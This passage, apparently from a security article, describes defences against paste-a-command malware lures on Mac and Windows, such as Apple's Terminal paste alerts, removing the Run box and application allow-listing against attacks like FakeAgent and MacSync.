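Developers get less protection. The first alert may never appear for them because they use Terminal regularly, and they are the people most likely to search for Homebrew, Claude Code or Codex. The second alert still applies, but only once Apple knows about the malware. The attackers behind the "Apple Support" chat infected a Huntress customer's Mac in July, four months after Apple introduced the alert. It is unclear whether the Mac had the update, or whether the alert appeared and the user dismissed it.

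Attackers can also tell readers to expect the alert and click past it. Apple's own guidance may make such instructions more believable. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2026) criticizes Apple for telling administrators to copy and paste a nearly unintelligible command to prepare for a network security change.

Free tools can add a similar check. BlockBlock, a Mac security program from Objective-See, intervenes when somebody pastes text into a terminal.

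Windows appears to have no equivalent. Windows Terminal, Microsoft's newer command window, normally asks for confirmation before pasting several lines, but it doesn't check where the text came from, and many of these lures use a single-line command.

Employers can remove the Run box, which some ClickFix pages tell Windows users to open. Tas calls this the best way to prevent such attacks and describes a Group Policy setting that lets administrators do it on many computers at once. Few office workers would miss the Run box. But a lure can send people to PowerShell instead, so employers would also have to restrict PowerShell, at least for staff who don't need it.

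### Allow-lists for programs

Huntress also recommends application allow-listing, which lets a computer run only approved programs. Administrators can approve a program by its publisher's signature, its location on disk, or a hash of the exact file.

The choice matters in the FakeAgent and "Plus 5.6" cases because the attackers used genuine signed programs from JetBrains and Canon to load their own code. A company that approved everything signed by JetBrains would have let the program start. To stop the attack, its allow-list would also have had to cover the libraries that programs load. AppLocker, one of Microsoft's allow-listing tools, doesn't check libraries unless an administrator turns that on. An allow-list that didn't include JetBrains software would have blocked the program even without the library check.

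On a Mac, an allow-list could have stopped the AMOS program, since its signature didn't identify a developer. It would have been less effective against the July version of MacSync, which ran its theft script in memory using tools that come with macOS. The allow-list might have blocked the remote access trojan that followed, but the script could already have stolen the passwords by then.

For that reason, Huntress advises companies to monitor computers as well, in particular for new scheduled tasks and antivirus exceptions, both of which the FakeAgent attackers created. Monitoring detects an attack only after it has started, so the company also has to cancel the employee's open sessions and change any passwords and keys that the malware could have copied.

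Strict allow-lists are easiest to maintain for staff who use the same few programs every day. Developers often install new tools, and waiting for approval each time would slow their work considerably. Their computers often hold keys to code and servers, so a company might instead store those keys elsewhere or have developers try new tools on a separate machine.
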